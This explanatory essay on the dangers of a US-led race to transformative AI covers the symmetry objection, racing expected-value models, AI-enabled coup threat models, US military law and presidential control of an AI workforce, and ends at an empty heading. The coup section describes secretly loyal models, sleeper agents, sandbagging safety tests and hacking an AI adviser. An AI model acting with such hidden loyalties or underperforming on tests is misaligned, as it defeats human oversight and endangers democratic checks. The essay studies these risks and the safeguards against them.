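# Dangers of a United States–led transition to transformative AI

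## The case for an American lead and the objection to it

American and Chinese companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with the American ones somewhat ahead. Since 2024 some technologists and officials in the United States have argued that the country must keep that lead, and race for it if necessary, because AI may soon become transformative. Transformative AI would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by doing most of the work that people now do. In a US-led transition, American companies or the American government would hold the most capable systems during that change. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

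The symmetry objection is that an American lead also risks catastrophe, for example through a coup or a government that no longer answers to anyone, so the case for racing China is weaker than it looks. The objection concerns how much better one should expect an American-led outcome to be than a Chinese-led one, and it does not require the two countries to be equally dangerous.

### The argument for leading

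Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would in effect employ billions of automated scientists and engineers, and might make a century's progress in military technology in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with equipment some 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage, even against a state with nuclear weapons.

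Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014. It is large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that advocates of racing seldom use the term, but that some of their phrases, such as "robust military superiority", amount to the same thing.

Aschenbrenner, writing in 2024, then argues that China could get there first. He says its factories could make adequate chips, it had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and its spies could steal key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. In June 2026, Drexel wrote in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that the best Chinese models tend to trail the American ones by only months.

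On this view, a Chinese lead would be so much worse because it could make dictatorship permanent. Past dictatorships all ended eventually, but a ruler with robotic police, AI that screens every citizen for dissent and an army programmed for perfect obedience would no longer need to fear a coup or a revolt. The result would be lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that is very hard to reverse. Aschenbrenner points to the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the censorship of private messages as signs of what the Chinese Communist Party would do with this power. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he puts his faith in error correction, experiment and competition, which a free society allows and a locked-in dictatorship would end. This is the best ground for the argument because it does not assume that American values are right, and so should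 also persuade someone who thinks poorly of American conduct.

A lead also gives the United States time for safety work. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during the most dangerous period to make sure its systems were safe, which a two-month lead would not allow. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would not provide that time, because a few months of cheating might bring a permanent advantage. He proposes that the United States get clearly ahead first, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against proliferation.

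Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but gave the leading role to a coalition of democracies. Under his "entente strategy", the coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with a growing number of countries that supported the coalition's aims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his hope that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences. He objects to racing itself, so his argument would apply even if the United States governed itself perfectly.

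### How Amodei's position has moved

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 and described by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as a sequel to his 2024 essay, ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with strong AI industries, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei places democracies second because AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round the safeguards that normally stop soldiers and intelligence services from turning on the population. Some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would still arm democracies with AI and refuse to sell chips to China. However, he would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and require close oversight of autonomous weapons, perhaps by branches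 of government other than the executive.

This may not have been a change of mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, and on China policy that seems right. The larger shift came later in the year. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) recounts that in June Amodei proposed giving governments the power to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that independent assessors judged too dangerous. In September a CBS interviewer asked him whether he would give up the technology to the government. He replied, according to the newsletter Obsolete, that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could, and that he would prefer some form of joint governance by several elected governments.

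Amodei was speaking about control of Anthropic, and he did not name the United States or equate Washington with Beijing. In January he had already ranked democratic governments as a greater threat than companies. Still, he now thinks no single government can safely hold the technology, and an American lead may put it in the hands of one. He also said that joint governance would take years to build. Obsolete notes that he also estimates very powerful AI could arrive as early as next year. If he is right about both, the transition will be well under way before joint oversight exists.

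### From rivals abroad to checks at home

Mateusz divides the racing argument into four claims: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the United States can get it soon enough, and that racing remains the best bet once rivals react. The symmetry objection applies to the second claim.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop the objection by adopting the racers' premises, without defending them, and working out the consequences. They agree that a world under American influence would be better than one under Chinese or Russian influence if the United States keeps its liberal and democratic character, but they argue that winning the race would probably destroy that character. Katzke also works at Convergence Analysis, so the two texts are not independent.

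Katzke and Futerman begin with the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would overpower other states, including nuclear-armed ones. A small number of people would control such a system: one company, one project leader, or one part of the national security establishment. They would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as over foreign armies, which makes a successful coup far more likely. Liberal democracy would then depend on their goodwill and competence. To avoid this, the developers would have to build a system that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a good soldier refuses an illegal order, and that is accountable to democratic institutions. That takes time and public scrutiny, which a race does not allow because the project has to be fast and secret. Katzke and Futerman suspect that no design may be good enough.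 In that case, the best available outcome is enlightened despotism, and the reason to prefer an American victory no longer holds.

The objection depends almost entirely on the inference that an AI able to defeat foreign armies could also overcome domestic checks. In one respect, overcoming those checks is easier than Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. People who want to take over their own government do not have to find enemy submarines or survive a nuclear strike, so a system well short of decisive strategic advantage might be enough. But military superiority abroad does not always bring control at home. The United States had a monopoly of nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and its presidents still lost votes in Congress and cases in court, partly because an atomic bomb is useless for governing a country and partly because many people had to cooperate before anyone could use one. The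 objection therefore also needs the premise that a few people could direct the AI without the consent of many others. Amodei supplies this premise when he says how few operators the tools require. Aschenbrenner supplies it unintentionally, since an army programmed to obey one leader would obey an elected one as well. He concedes that anyone holding such power would feel a "terrible temptation" to use it, and hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the Constitution. Amadori and colleagues likewise note that a state which won the race might not remain stable internally.

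The objection also depends on how AI spreads. If it spreads gradually through many economies, as steam and electricity did, Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that the leader would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, and the route to domestic takeover they describe becomes much less certain. Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who wants the United States to lead, thinks either side is unlikely to gain a lead big enough for hegemony. But he also argues that American values will not spread just because American technology is ahead, and that American AI may already be weakening democracy more than it strengthens it, through deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and the amplification of extreme content. The argument from decisive advantage does not cover these slower dangers, so they need separate evidence.

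### Why the size of the gap matters

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state might reason. American leaders put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at 10%. They believe there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, and they consider Chinese dominance just as bad as loss of control, so they build. This calculation leaves out the risk of a domestic seizure of power. Suppose that a system under full human control had more than a one-in-nine chance of leading to such a seizure, and that this was equally bad. The total risk of building would then exceed 20%, and holding back would be the better choice.

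A more general version lets the outcomes differ in value. Assume that either the United States or China will lead, and score outcomes on a scale on which a catastrophe such as nuclear war or loss of control is worth 0. A Chinese-led outcome is worth C and an American-led one C + G, where G is the gap. Without racing, the United States leads with probability p, and the expected value is C + pG. Racing raises that probability by q but adds a risk r of catastrophe, which makes the expected value (1 − r)(C + (p + q)G). Racing pays only if

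r < qG / (C + (p + q)G).

If p = 0.6, q = 0.2 and C = 40 (illustrative values that nobody has measured), then with a gap of 40, racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 8/72, or 11.1%, to the risk of catastrophe. With a gap of 20, the limit falls to 4/56, or 7.1%. If there is no gap, no added risk is worth taking. The limit also depends on q. If racing raised the chance of an American lead by only 0.1, the limit with a gap of 40 would be 5.9%. Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese leadership, as of early 2025, that it seeks a decisive advantage through AI, and warns that an American crash programme might provoke it to try. In that case, racing would add less to the American chances than its advocates suppose.

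The dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap* belong in different terms of the formula. Katzke and Futerman warn that rivals could start a war to stop the American project and that haste could lead to loss of control. Both of these dangers belong in r. They also warn of the concentration of power, through a coup or an unchecked presidency. That danger belongs in G because it lowers the value of an American-led outcome, and including it in r as well would count it twice.

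A danger in the United States narrows the gap between the two countries if it is particular to the United States, as dangers from its unmatched military reach abroad may be. Dangers that may arise in both countries, such as AI surveillance by the state, need not narrow it. AI may also erase a difference that now exists between the countries. The table applies each case to the same illustrative numbers.

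| Case | Chinese-led outcome | American-led outcome | Gap | Highest added risk at which racing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 80 | 40 | 11.1% |
| A danger particular to the United States costs it 20 points | 40 | 60 | 20 | 7.1% |
| A shared danger costs both countries 20 points | 20 | 60 | 40 | 15.4% |
| AI erases the difference | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

A danger that takes the same amount from both outcomes raises the tolerable risk, perverse as that looks, because the gap between the outcomes stays the same while a catastrophe has less to destroy. If the danger takes the same percentage from both, the tolerable risk does not change. Shared dangers are therefore a poor argument for letting China lead, though they are a good argument for an agreement that nobody builds the system yet. The formula leaves out this option, which Katzke and Futerman favour. They think that both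 governments would prefer mutual restraint if each could verify the other's, and that data centres are large enough to make verification feasible. Aschenbrenner thinks cheating would be too easy.

Differences between the United States and China that AI would erase are the hardest to recognise, because the mechanism may be the same in both countries. American checks on power rest in part on soldiers, officials and employees who can refuse to cooperate. AI that replaces these people removes that protection in both countries, but China has less to lose because its checks are already weaker. A danger both countries face can therefore still count mostly against the United States when the two are compared.

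Several different kinds of evidence bear on the size of the gap. Threat models describe how a small group might use AI to take over a state. They can show that a route exists, but not how likely anyone is to follow it. Lawyers have examined what a president could order an AI workforce to do. Market data show how much of frontier AI a few companies control, and reports on the 2026 conflicts between the White House and those companies provide individual cases that are risky to generalise from. Historical records of American interventions, surveillance and corrected abuses are much richer, as are expert ratings of democracy, but they describe governments that still depended on human staff. Researchers have tested whose orders current models follow and how commercial AI affects its users' judgement, and have modelled whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent. There are also surveys,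 forecasts and a few published comparisons of American and Chinese leadership, but these reflect people's expectations of a situation that no one has yet seen.

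## How AI could make a coup possible in the United States

The symmetry objection assumes that a few people could direct AI without the consent of many others. The most detailed argument for this assumption uses threat modelling, a method from computer security in which analysts list who might attack, what each attacker would need and which defences could stop them. The argument applies to the United States only if every step in it could happen given American laws and the American army.

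### Why coups have needed people

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why about half of all coups fail. According to a review in War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*, most of the officers he asked joined the side that was more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, and told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. Singh rejects the older views that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

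Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are going to do. Plotters therefore try to bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, objects that Singh gives too much weight to control of information, since the Turkish plotters of 2016 took over national broadcasting and still failed.

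If Singh is even roughly right, a soldier who refuses to join a coup both weakens it and shows everyone else that it may fail. A commander with a force of machines does not have to persuade it, but he still has to keep the army's human soldiers from intervening.

### How rare coups are in rich democracies

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. More than two thirds took place in Africa and the Americas. Europe had 12, or 2.6%, and four of those succeeded. *Coups and regimes* later counted 491 attempts in the same dataset over more than 12,000 country-years, a rate of about 4%. The totals depend on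 the definition. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which also registers conspiracies, lists 472 realized coups and 408 attempts since 1945.

Wealth and democracy are both associated with a lower risk of coups. Over 90% of coups have occurred under undemocratic governments, according to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* considers 29 coups after 2010, 22 of which took place in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations ranking of human development. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated that a country with the income and political history of the United States would be extremely unlikely to revert to authoritarian rule.

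These figures are less reassuring than they appear. Powell and Thyne left out 52 seizures of power by leaders already in office, often called self-coups, so a president who used AI to stay in power would not appear in their data. Treisman does count incumbents, who account for between 39% and 76% of democratic breakdowns, depending on the index and the period. Incumbents now end democracies more often than coups do, mainly because coups have become much rarer.

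The other difficulty is that the armies in all these cases were made up of people. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) point out that neither France nor Syria had had a successful coup for more than thirty years, yet specialists would agree that the risk was much higher in Syria. A history without coups is reassuring only as long as whatever prevented them remains in place. If American soldiers' readiness to refuse is part of what has prevented coups, that history is weak evidence about an army that has replaced those soldiers with AI.

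### Three ways round human consent

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They described such AI as far beyond the systems of the time but plausible within five or ten years. They identify three changes that would make coups easier, even in established democracies.

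One risk is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce is openly built to obey one leader above the law or the institution. This can happen without a plot. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The president insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

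Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its stated users. The person most likely to instill it is the head of an AI company who has replaced most of the engineers with obedient AI. He could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until a compromised model was designing equipment for the army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought considered AI deception in 2025 basic and easy to detect, but auditors might later have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

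The remaining danger is exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking and strategy. If everybody had such AI, people could use it to keep one another in check. But companies already use their models internally for months before release, and they will probably never release the most dangerous capabilities. Once AI does the research, few employees will need access either, so an executive or a senior official might have capabilities that nobody outside a small group knew about. That person could also tell a loyal model to underperform on safety tests.

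These conditions reinforce each other. A president with a superhuman AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the armed forces, and a chief executive with the best AI researchers could have them build a secret loyalty into AI systems that no one else could detect.

### The routes through military AI

Forethought describes four ways someone could turn military AI against the state. The table lists what each requires and the main safeguard proposed against it.

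| Route | Who is best placed | What must already be true | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | President or senior officer | The military uses autonomous forces that put one person's orders first | Split control among several officers; train systems to refuse unlawful orders |
| Secret loyalty | Head of an AI company | A compromised model helped build the forces and passed the military's tests | Several independent suppliers; audits of models and training data |
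| Hacking | Anyone with far better cyber capabilities than the defenders | Autonomous forces are widespread and share weaknesses | Use the best AI to secure military systems before others get it |
| Secret build-up of weapons | Head of an AI company, or a head of state | AI can design and make weapons without human workers | Government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to arms |

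The build-up is the only route that does not require the armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons first. The other routes require some adoption but not full automation, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. Stopping those units would raise Singh's problem again, since most of the army might still be human and would have to stand aside.

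AI might also help plotters with "making a fact", or convincing the military that a coup has already succeeded. In one scenario, officers have come to rely on a single AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. No radio broadcast could do this on the same scale, and the plotters would not need robots. A leader could also avoid open force by using AI to prosecute opponents selectively and replace officials who resist.

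Of the four military routes, the flawed command structure seems the most plausible in the United States. It builds on authority the president already has and could come about through haste and ambiguity. The secret build-up, by contrast, requires a company to hide an industrial effort from a government with strong reason to watch it.

### The arithmetic of refusal

An illegal order is more likely to be carried out if fewer people have to comply with it. Suppose an order needs the compliance of 20 people, each of whom has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If AI does the work of 17 of them, the chance that the remaining three comply is 0.8^3, or about 51%. To have the same chance of success with all 20 people, a leader would have to reduce each person's chance of refusing from 20% to about 3.3%.

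The 0.2 chance of refusal is an illustration, and it is crude to assume that people decide independently, because officers watch each other, as Singh found. Suppose that half the time everyone believes the coup is winning and each person refuses with probability 0.02, and half the time everyone believes it is failing and each refuses with probability 0.38. The average is still 0.2, but an order that must pass through 20 people now succeeds 33% of the time.

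A leader can also replace people who refuse. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. His attorney general and deputy attorney general both refused and left office, but the third in line carried out the order. If each person independently has a 20% chance of refusing, a leader who can try two people for a post will be refused by both only 4% of the time.

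| Assumption | 20 people must comply | 3 people must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Each refuses independently with probability 0.2 | 1.2% | 51% |
| Same average, but everyone shares a belief about who is winning | 33% | 59% |
| Independent refusals, and the leader can replace each refuser once | 44% | 88% |

Under the first assumption, removing 17 people makes success more than forty times as likely. Under the others, it makes success about twice as likely, or slightly less. The simple calculation therefore exaggerates both how safe the United States is now and how much difference AI would make. It also leaves out the time needed to replace an official. Doing so takes hours or days and creates a public scandal, and in that time Congress, the courts and the rest of the army can react.

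A count of those who could block a coup by refusing orders should include AI systems, but 20 copies of one model should count as roughly one person. If the model follows an order in one post, it will probably follow the same order in the others. Whether the model would refuse depends on its training, and researchers have begun to test how current models respond to such orders.

### American law and American soldiers

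American soldiers swear to support and defend the Constitution. Military law requires them to obey lawful orders and does not excuse them for carrying out plainly criminal ones. But it also presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks a court martial. The duty to refuse is therefore strongest when an order is flagrantly illegal, such as an order to arrest Congress, and weak when a competent lawyer could defend the order.

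The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops when he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. This leaves much of the judgement to him. The Posse Comitatus Act would still apply to someone who sent robots instead of soldiers, but prosecution would come only afterwards, if at all, and federal prosecutors work for the president. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order when they receive it, but robots could do so only if someone had built them to.

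In February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the head of the Navy, the deputy head of the Air Force and the most senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether an order is legal, and Hegseth said he did not want them to be roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders. Every remaining officer has now seen that resistance may lead to removal. This makes officers less likely to refuse orders, and it makes their decisions less independent because they are all responding to the same information. Presidents are entitled to choose their commanders, however, and the dismissals do not show that the successors would join a coup.

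### What the National Guard cases showed

The National Guard normally serves under state governors, but a president can call it into federal service under certain conditions. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump took control of 4,000 members of the California Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that District Judge Charles Breyer quickly ruled against the deployment. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then let it go ahead, saying that courts owed the president great deference. It also reports that another panel relied on that decision, and partly on data the Justice Department later admitted were false, to allow troops in Portland, Oregon.

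The legal trend reversed on 23 December 2025, when the Supreme Court took a narrow view of the statute in a case from Illinois. The statute allows a call-up when the president cannot execute the law with "regular forces", and the Court concluded that this phrase probably means the armed forces, not the police or federal agents. Federalized troops received orders to leave Los Angeles the same month.

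On 23 October 2026 the same three Ninth Circuit judges ruled two to one that the Los Angeles order had been unlawful. One judge in the majority was a Trump appointee. *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, explains that federal law generally bars the regular military from law enforcement, that the administration had not shown it met the statute's requirements, and that sporadic violence at protests did not amount to a rebellion. The administration had asked to drop its appeal before the decision, but the majority refused, partly to prevent a party from escaping a binding precedent that way. The dissenting judge thought the court should have allowed the administration to drop the appeal, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*. A separate deployment in Washington continued on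 a different legal basis.

The rulings, and the president's withdrawal of the troops after he lost, are good evidence that American courts still restrain a president's use of troops. They are weaker evidence for the protection that matters most to the threat model. The soldiers went where the president sent them, and the order failed in court about six months later, whereas a coup counts as successful after seven days. The rulings also concern only the weaker of the president's powers to deploy troops, because he had not invoked the Insurrection Act.

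An AI force would have mattered in Los Angeles if the president had defied the judges, though it would not have changed the legal outcome. Human officers would have had to choose between him and the court, whereas an AI force with singular loyalty to him would not. The officers would have known that a judge had called the order illegal, which removes much of the ambiguity that normally favours obedience.

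### Objections to the threat model

The American military adopts new technology slowly, and its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Forethought expects pressures such as a race with China to create such urgency. An administration can also rewrite the directive without Congress because it is a Pentagon policy.

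*Increased army mechanization reduces the risk of a coup d'état* summarises a finding that countries whose armies rely more on tanks and armoured vehicles, relative to personnel, have a lower risk of a coup. This is a reason not to assume that fewer soldiers always means more danger. But the finding is an association, and tanks still have crews, so it cannot settle how removing the crews would affect the risk.

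Another objection is that the United States has several armed services and 50 state National Guards, and no general commands them all. A rogue officer or company would have to overcome or deceive most of them. But rivalry between the services offers less protection against a president, who already commands them, and the litigation in California was about whether he could take control of the Guard as well.

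Having many suppliers is also a strong defence against secret loyalty but a poor one against singular loyalty. If competing companies provide the AI, one compromised model cannot control everything, and the models can monitor each other. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all rely on one company's AI to design their products, since that would bring back the single point of failure. But a president who openly demands obedience can write that requirement into every supplier's contract.

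### How far the safeguards answer

The best safeguard against an obedient AI army is to put people back into the chain of command. Forethought suggests that different officers should control small groups of autonomous weapons, or that large groups should act only after several officials have approved the order, perhaps with a judicial veto. Either arrangement would restore some of the opportunities to refuse orders that automation removed. A more speculative proposal would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could be used against a human insurrection. This rule would be easier to build into a machine than the whole of the law, and it extends a principle that Americans know from the Posse Comitatus Act. There should also be an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

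Training machines to refuse unlawful orders is hard because it is not always clear which orders are unlawful. In June 2025 a district judge found the Los Angeles deployment unlawful and three appeal judges let it continue, but in October 2026 two of those three ruled against it. A robot ordered to obey the law would have had no clear answer for 16 months. If it deferred to a court, that court could in principle use it to seize power, as Forethought recognises. The proposed remedy is to test systems on a very large number of strange and disputed cases before deployment. This would help with foreseeable disputes, but it cannot provide an agreed answer when judges disagree.

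The proposals for preventing secret loyalties are more technical. Outside auditors would examine the model, its training data and the code that produced it. Different teams would control different stages of development, so that no executive could alter a model alone, and a digital fingerprint taken after training would reveal later tampering. These measures resemble ordinary controls against insider fraud. A company could adopt many of them now, but their weakness is that they are meant to restrain the people who run the company.

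A leader determined to seize power could try to remove any of these protections. Forethought replies that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This is persuasive, because a safeguard that makes a plot slow and visible gives others time to act. Forethought also argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, but here Forethought underestimates how much pressure a government can put on a supplier. Anthropic came under such pressure in 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

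### How China's army changes the comparison

The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, and the Party's leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the commission that commands it. An AI force built to obey the Party leadership would therefore break no rule comparable to the American oath. Human commanders can still refuse orders, as General Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when he would not lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership imprisoned him and used other commanders. Xi's purges of senior officers suggest that he does not take their loyalty for granted either. AI could free him from that worry and close off one of the few ways a Chinese leader can lose power. But Americans would lose more than Chinese citizens if soldiers could no longer refuse orders, because that check has helped to keep the American army out of politics and has seldom protected people in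 China.

How much this difference narrows the gap between American-led and Chinese-led outcomes depends on the probability of a coup, which a threat model cannot provide. Suppose an American lead has a 10% chance of ending in a coup, and the result would be as bad as a Chinese-led outcome, whose value stays at 40. In the earlier example, the gap falls from 40 points to 36, and the highest added risk at which racing is worthwhile falls from 11.1% to 10.5%. With a 50% chance of a coup, that limit falls to 7.1%. This danger alone could overturn the case for racing only if a coup were quite likely or its result were worse than Chinese dominance.

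## Legal analysis of a president with an AI workforce

A president could gain far more power than any predecessor without a coup, and largely without breaking the law, if AI let him direct the whole executive branch as closely as he directs his own staff. The legal basis for such control is the unitary executive theory. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, and defenders of the theory infer that he must control everyone who exercises it. The theory concerns who controls executive power, not how far that power extends, and prominent defenders deny that it lets a president disobey a statute.

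The law professor Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that practical limits on presidential power have always mattered more than constitutional ones. He recalls President Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. One person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees. Civil servants can delay an order or misread it, and some never learn what the president wants. They can also resign or talk to the press. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars, credits government whistleblowers with exposing the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. Rozenshtein co-wrote the agenda, so it is not independent support for his argument.

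### The power to dismiss

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds required by statute. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in Trump v. Slaughter, that this requirement was unconstitutional. It overruled Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 decision that had protected members of such commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day.

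The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom department heads appoint. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling may also affect the judges who hear cases inside agencies and the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Civil servants handle the files, and the administration has weakened their position by other means. In January 2025 Trump ordered a new employment category, later named Schedule Policy/Career, for career officials who influence policy. Officials in this category lose the right to appeal their dismissal to an independent board. The government's personnel office estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 posts, and issued the final rule in February 2026. The office's director said in August 2025 that he expected the federal workforce to shrink by about 300,000 that year.

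Dismissal is a clumsy way to control a bureaucracy because the president has to find out what an official did and then find someone better. The ruling matters for automation mainly because it lets him remove an agency head who refuses to install the AI system he prefers. The staff cuts reduce what a president can get done, but they also give agencies a reason to buy software that does the former employees' work.

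### How AI would remove the practical limits

Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms. Four extend what a president can do, and the fifth gives him control over how the executive branch does it. Rozenshtein thinks existing technology, or technology a few years away, would be enough for all five.

Courts usually defer to a president in an emergency. Emergencies used to be temporary, but Rozenshtein expects AI to make them almost permanent, because foreign attackers could use it to find weaknesses in power grids and banks faster than anyone can repair them. Each crisis would leave behind new monitoring of networks and payments. However, he overstates how far courts defer. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs, which Rozenshtein cites as an example.

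American law also assumes that officials will not enforce it fully. Legislators set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to ignore trivial cases, and because agencies have limited staff, courts seldom review decisions not to prosecute. Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering an AI system to identify everyone who has overstayed a visa and start proceedings against each of them. Judges might find nothing wrong, since the system would treat identical cases identically. The president might even argue that his duty to see the laws faithfully executed requires it. But arrests and hearings would still need people. Selective enforcement may be the greater danger, because if software can find an offence by almost anyone, a president can choose whom to punish and base every case on a real violation.

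The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, however much of it there is. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a scandal breaks in 2027, and a White House AI system sends each voter a different version of events and persuades social media companies to bury news of the investigation. He says the First Amendment would not prevent this, which is right about the messages but too sweeping about the companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously in NRA v. Vullo that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech, though it can be hard to prove that persuasion became coercion.

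National security secrecy already hides many decisions from Congress and the courts, and AI whose reasoning nobody can explain would add a second layer of secrecy. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box". Rozenshtein describes a scenario in which a military system detects a probe of the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables foreign military networks within three minutes, under authority that officials delegated in advance. Congressional leaders learn of it from the news. The president doesn't hear of it until breakfast, so AI weakens her control too, leaving the real decision to whoever wrote the delegated instructions.

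The unitary executive would become real through a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts until it can predict his opinion on anything, including wetlands permits and organic food labels. Agencies would check every memo against this model, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT". Officials could no longer claim not to know what the president wants, and software could search their messages for dissent. Rozenshtein sees a first step in the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created in 2025 to cut spending. DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to classify federal employees' responses to an email offering them deferred resignation.

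Rozenshtein suggests that the president could keep the model accurate by checking a few of its decisions, but the president would learn little from a small sample. Suppose the model decides a million matters a year and gets his view wrong in 1% of them. If he checks 50 at random, he has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of finding no mistakes, while 10,000 decisions that he would have rejected are issued in his name. The people who train the model could shift policy in a similarly small share of decisions without his noticing, so power would still be concentrated, but they would hold some of it.

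DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, expects in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the larger change will come from information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office. A president cannot read every file, but he could question a model that has read them all. Most current restrictions on government AI are executive orders or agency directives, which do not legally bind him. The Fourth Amendment would still limit his use of such a model to monitor Americans, and he might have to preserve its records.

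Most federal AI is probably far from either vision. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the government's April 2026 inventory listed 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilot. Agencies put 445 of them, or 12%, in the high-impact category, which covers AI that can influence decisions about a citizen's legal position or material interests. Three departments (Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security) reported 384 of those. A count of uses does not measure how often officials overrule the software.

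### One grant, decided by people and by software

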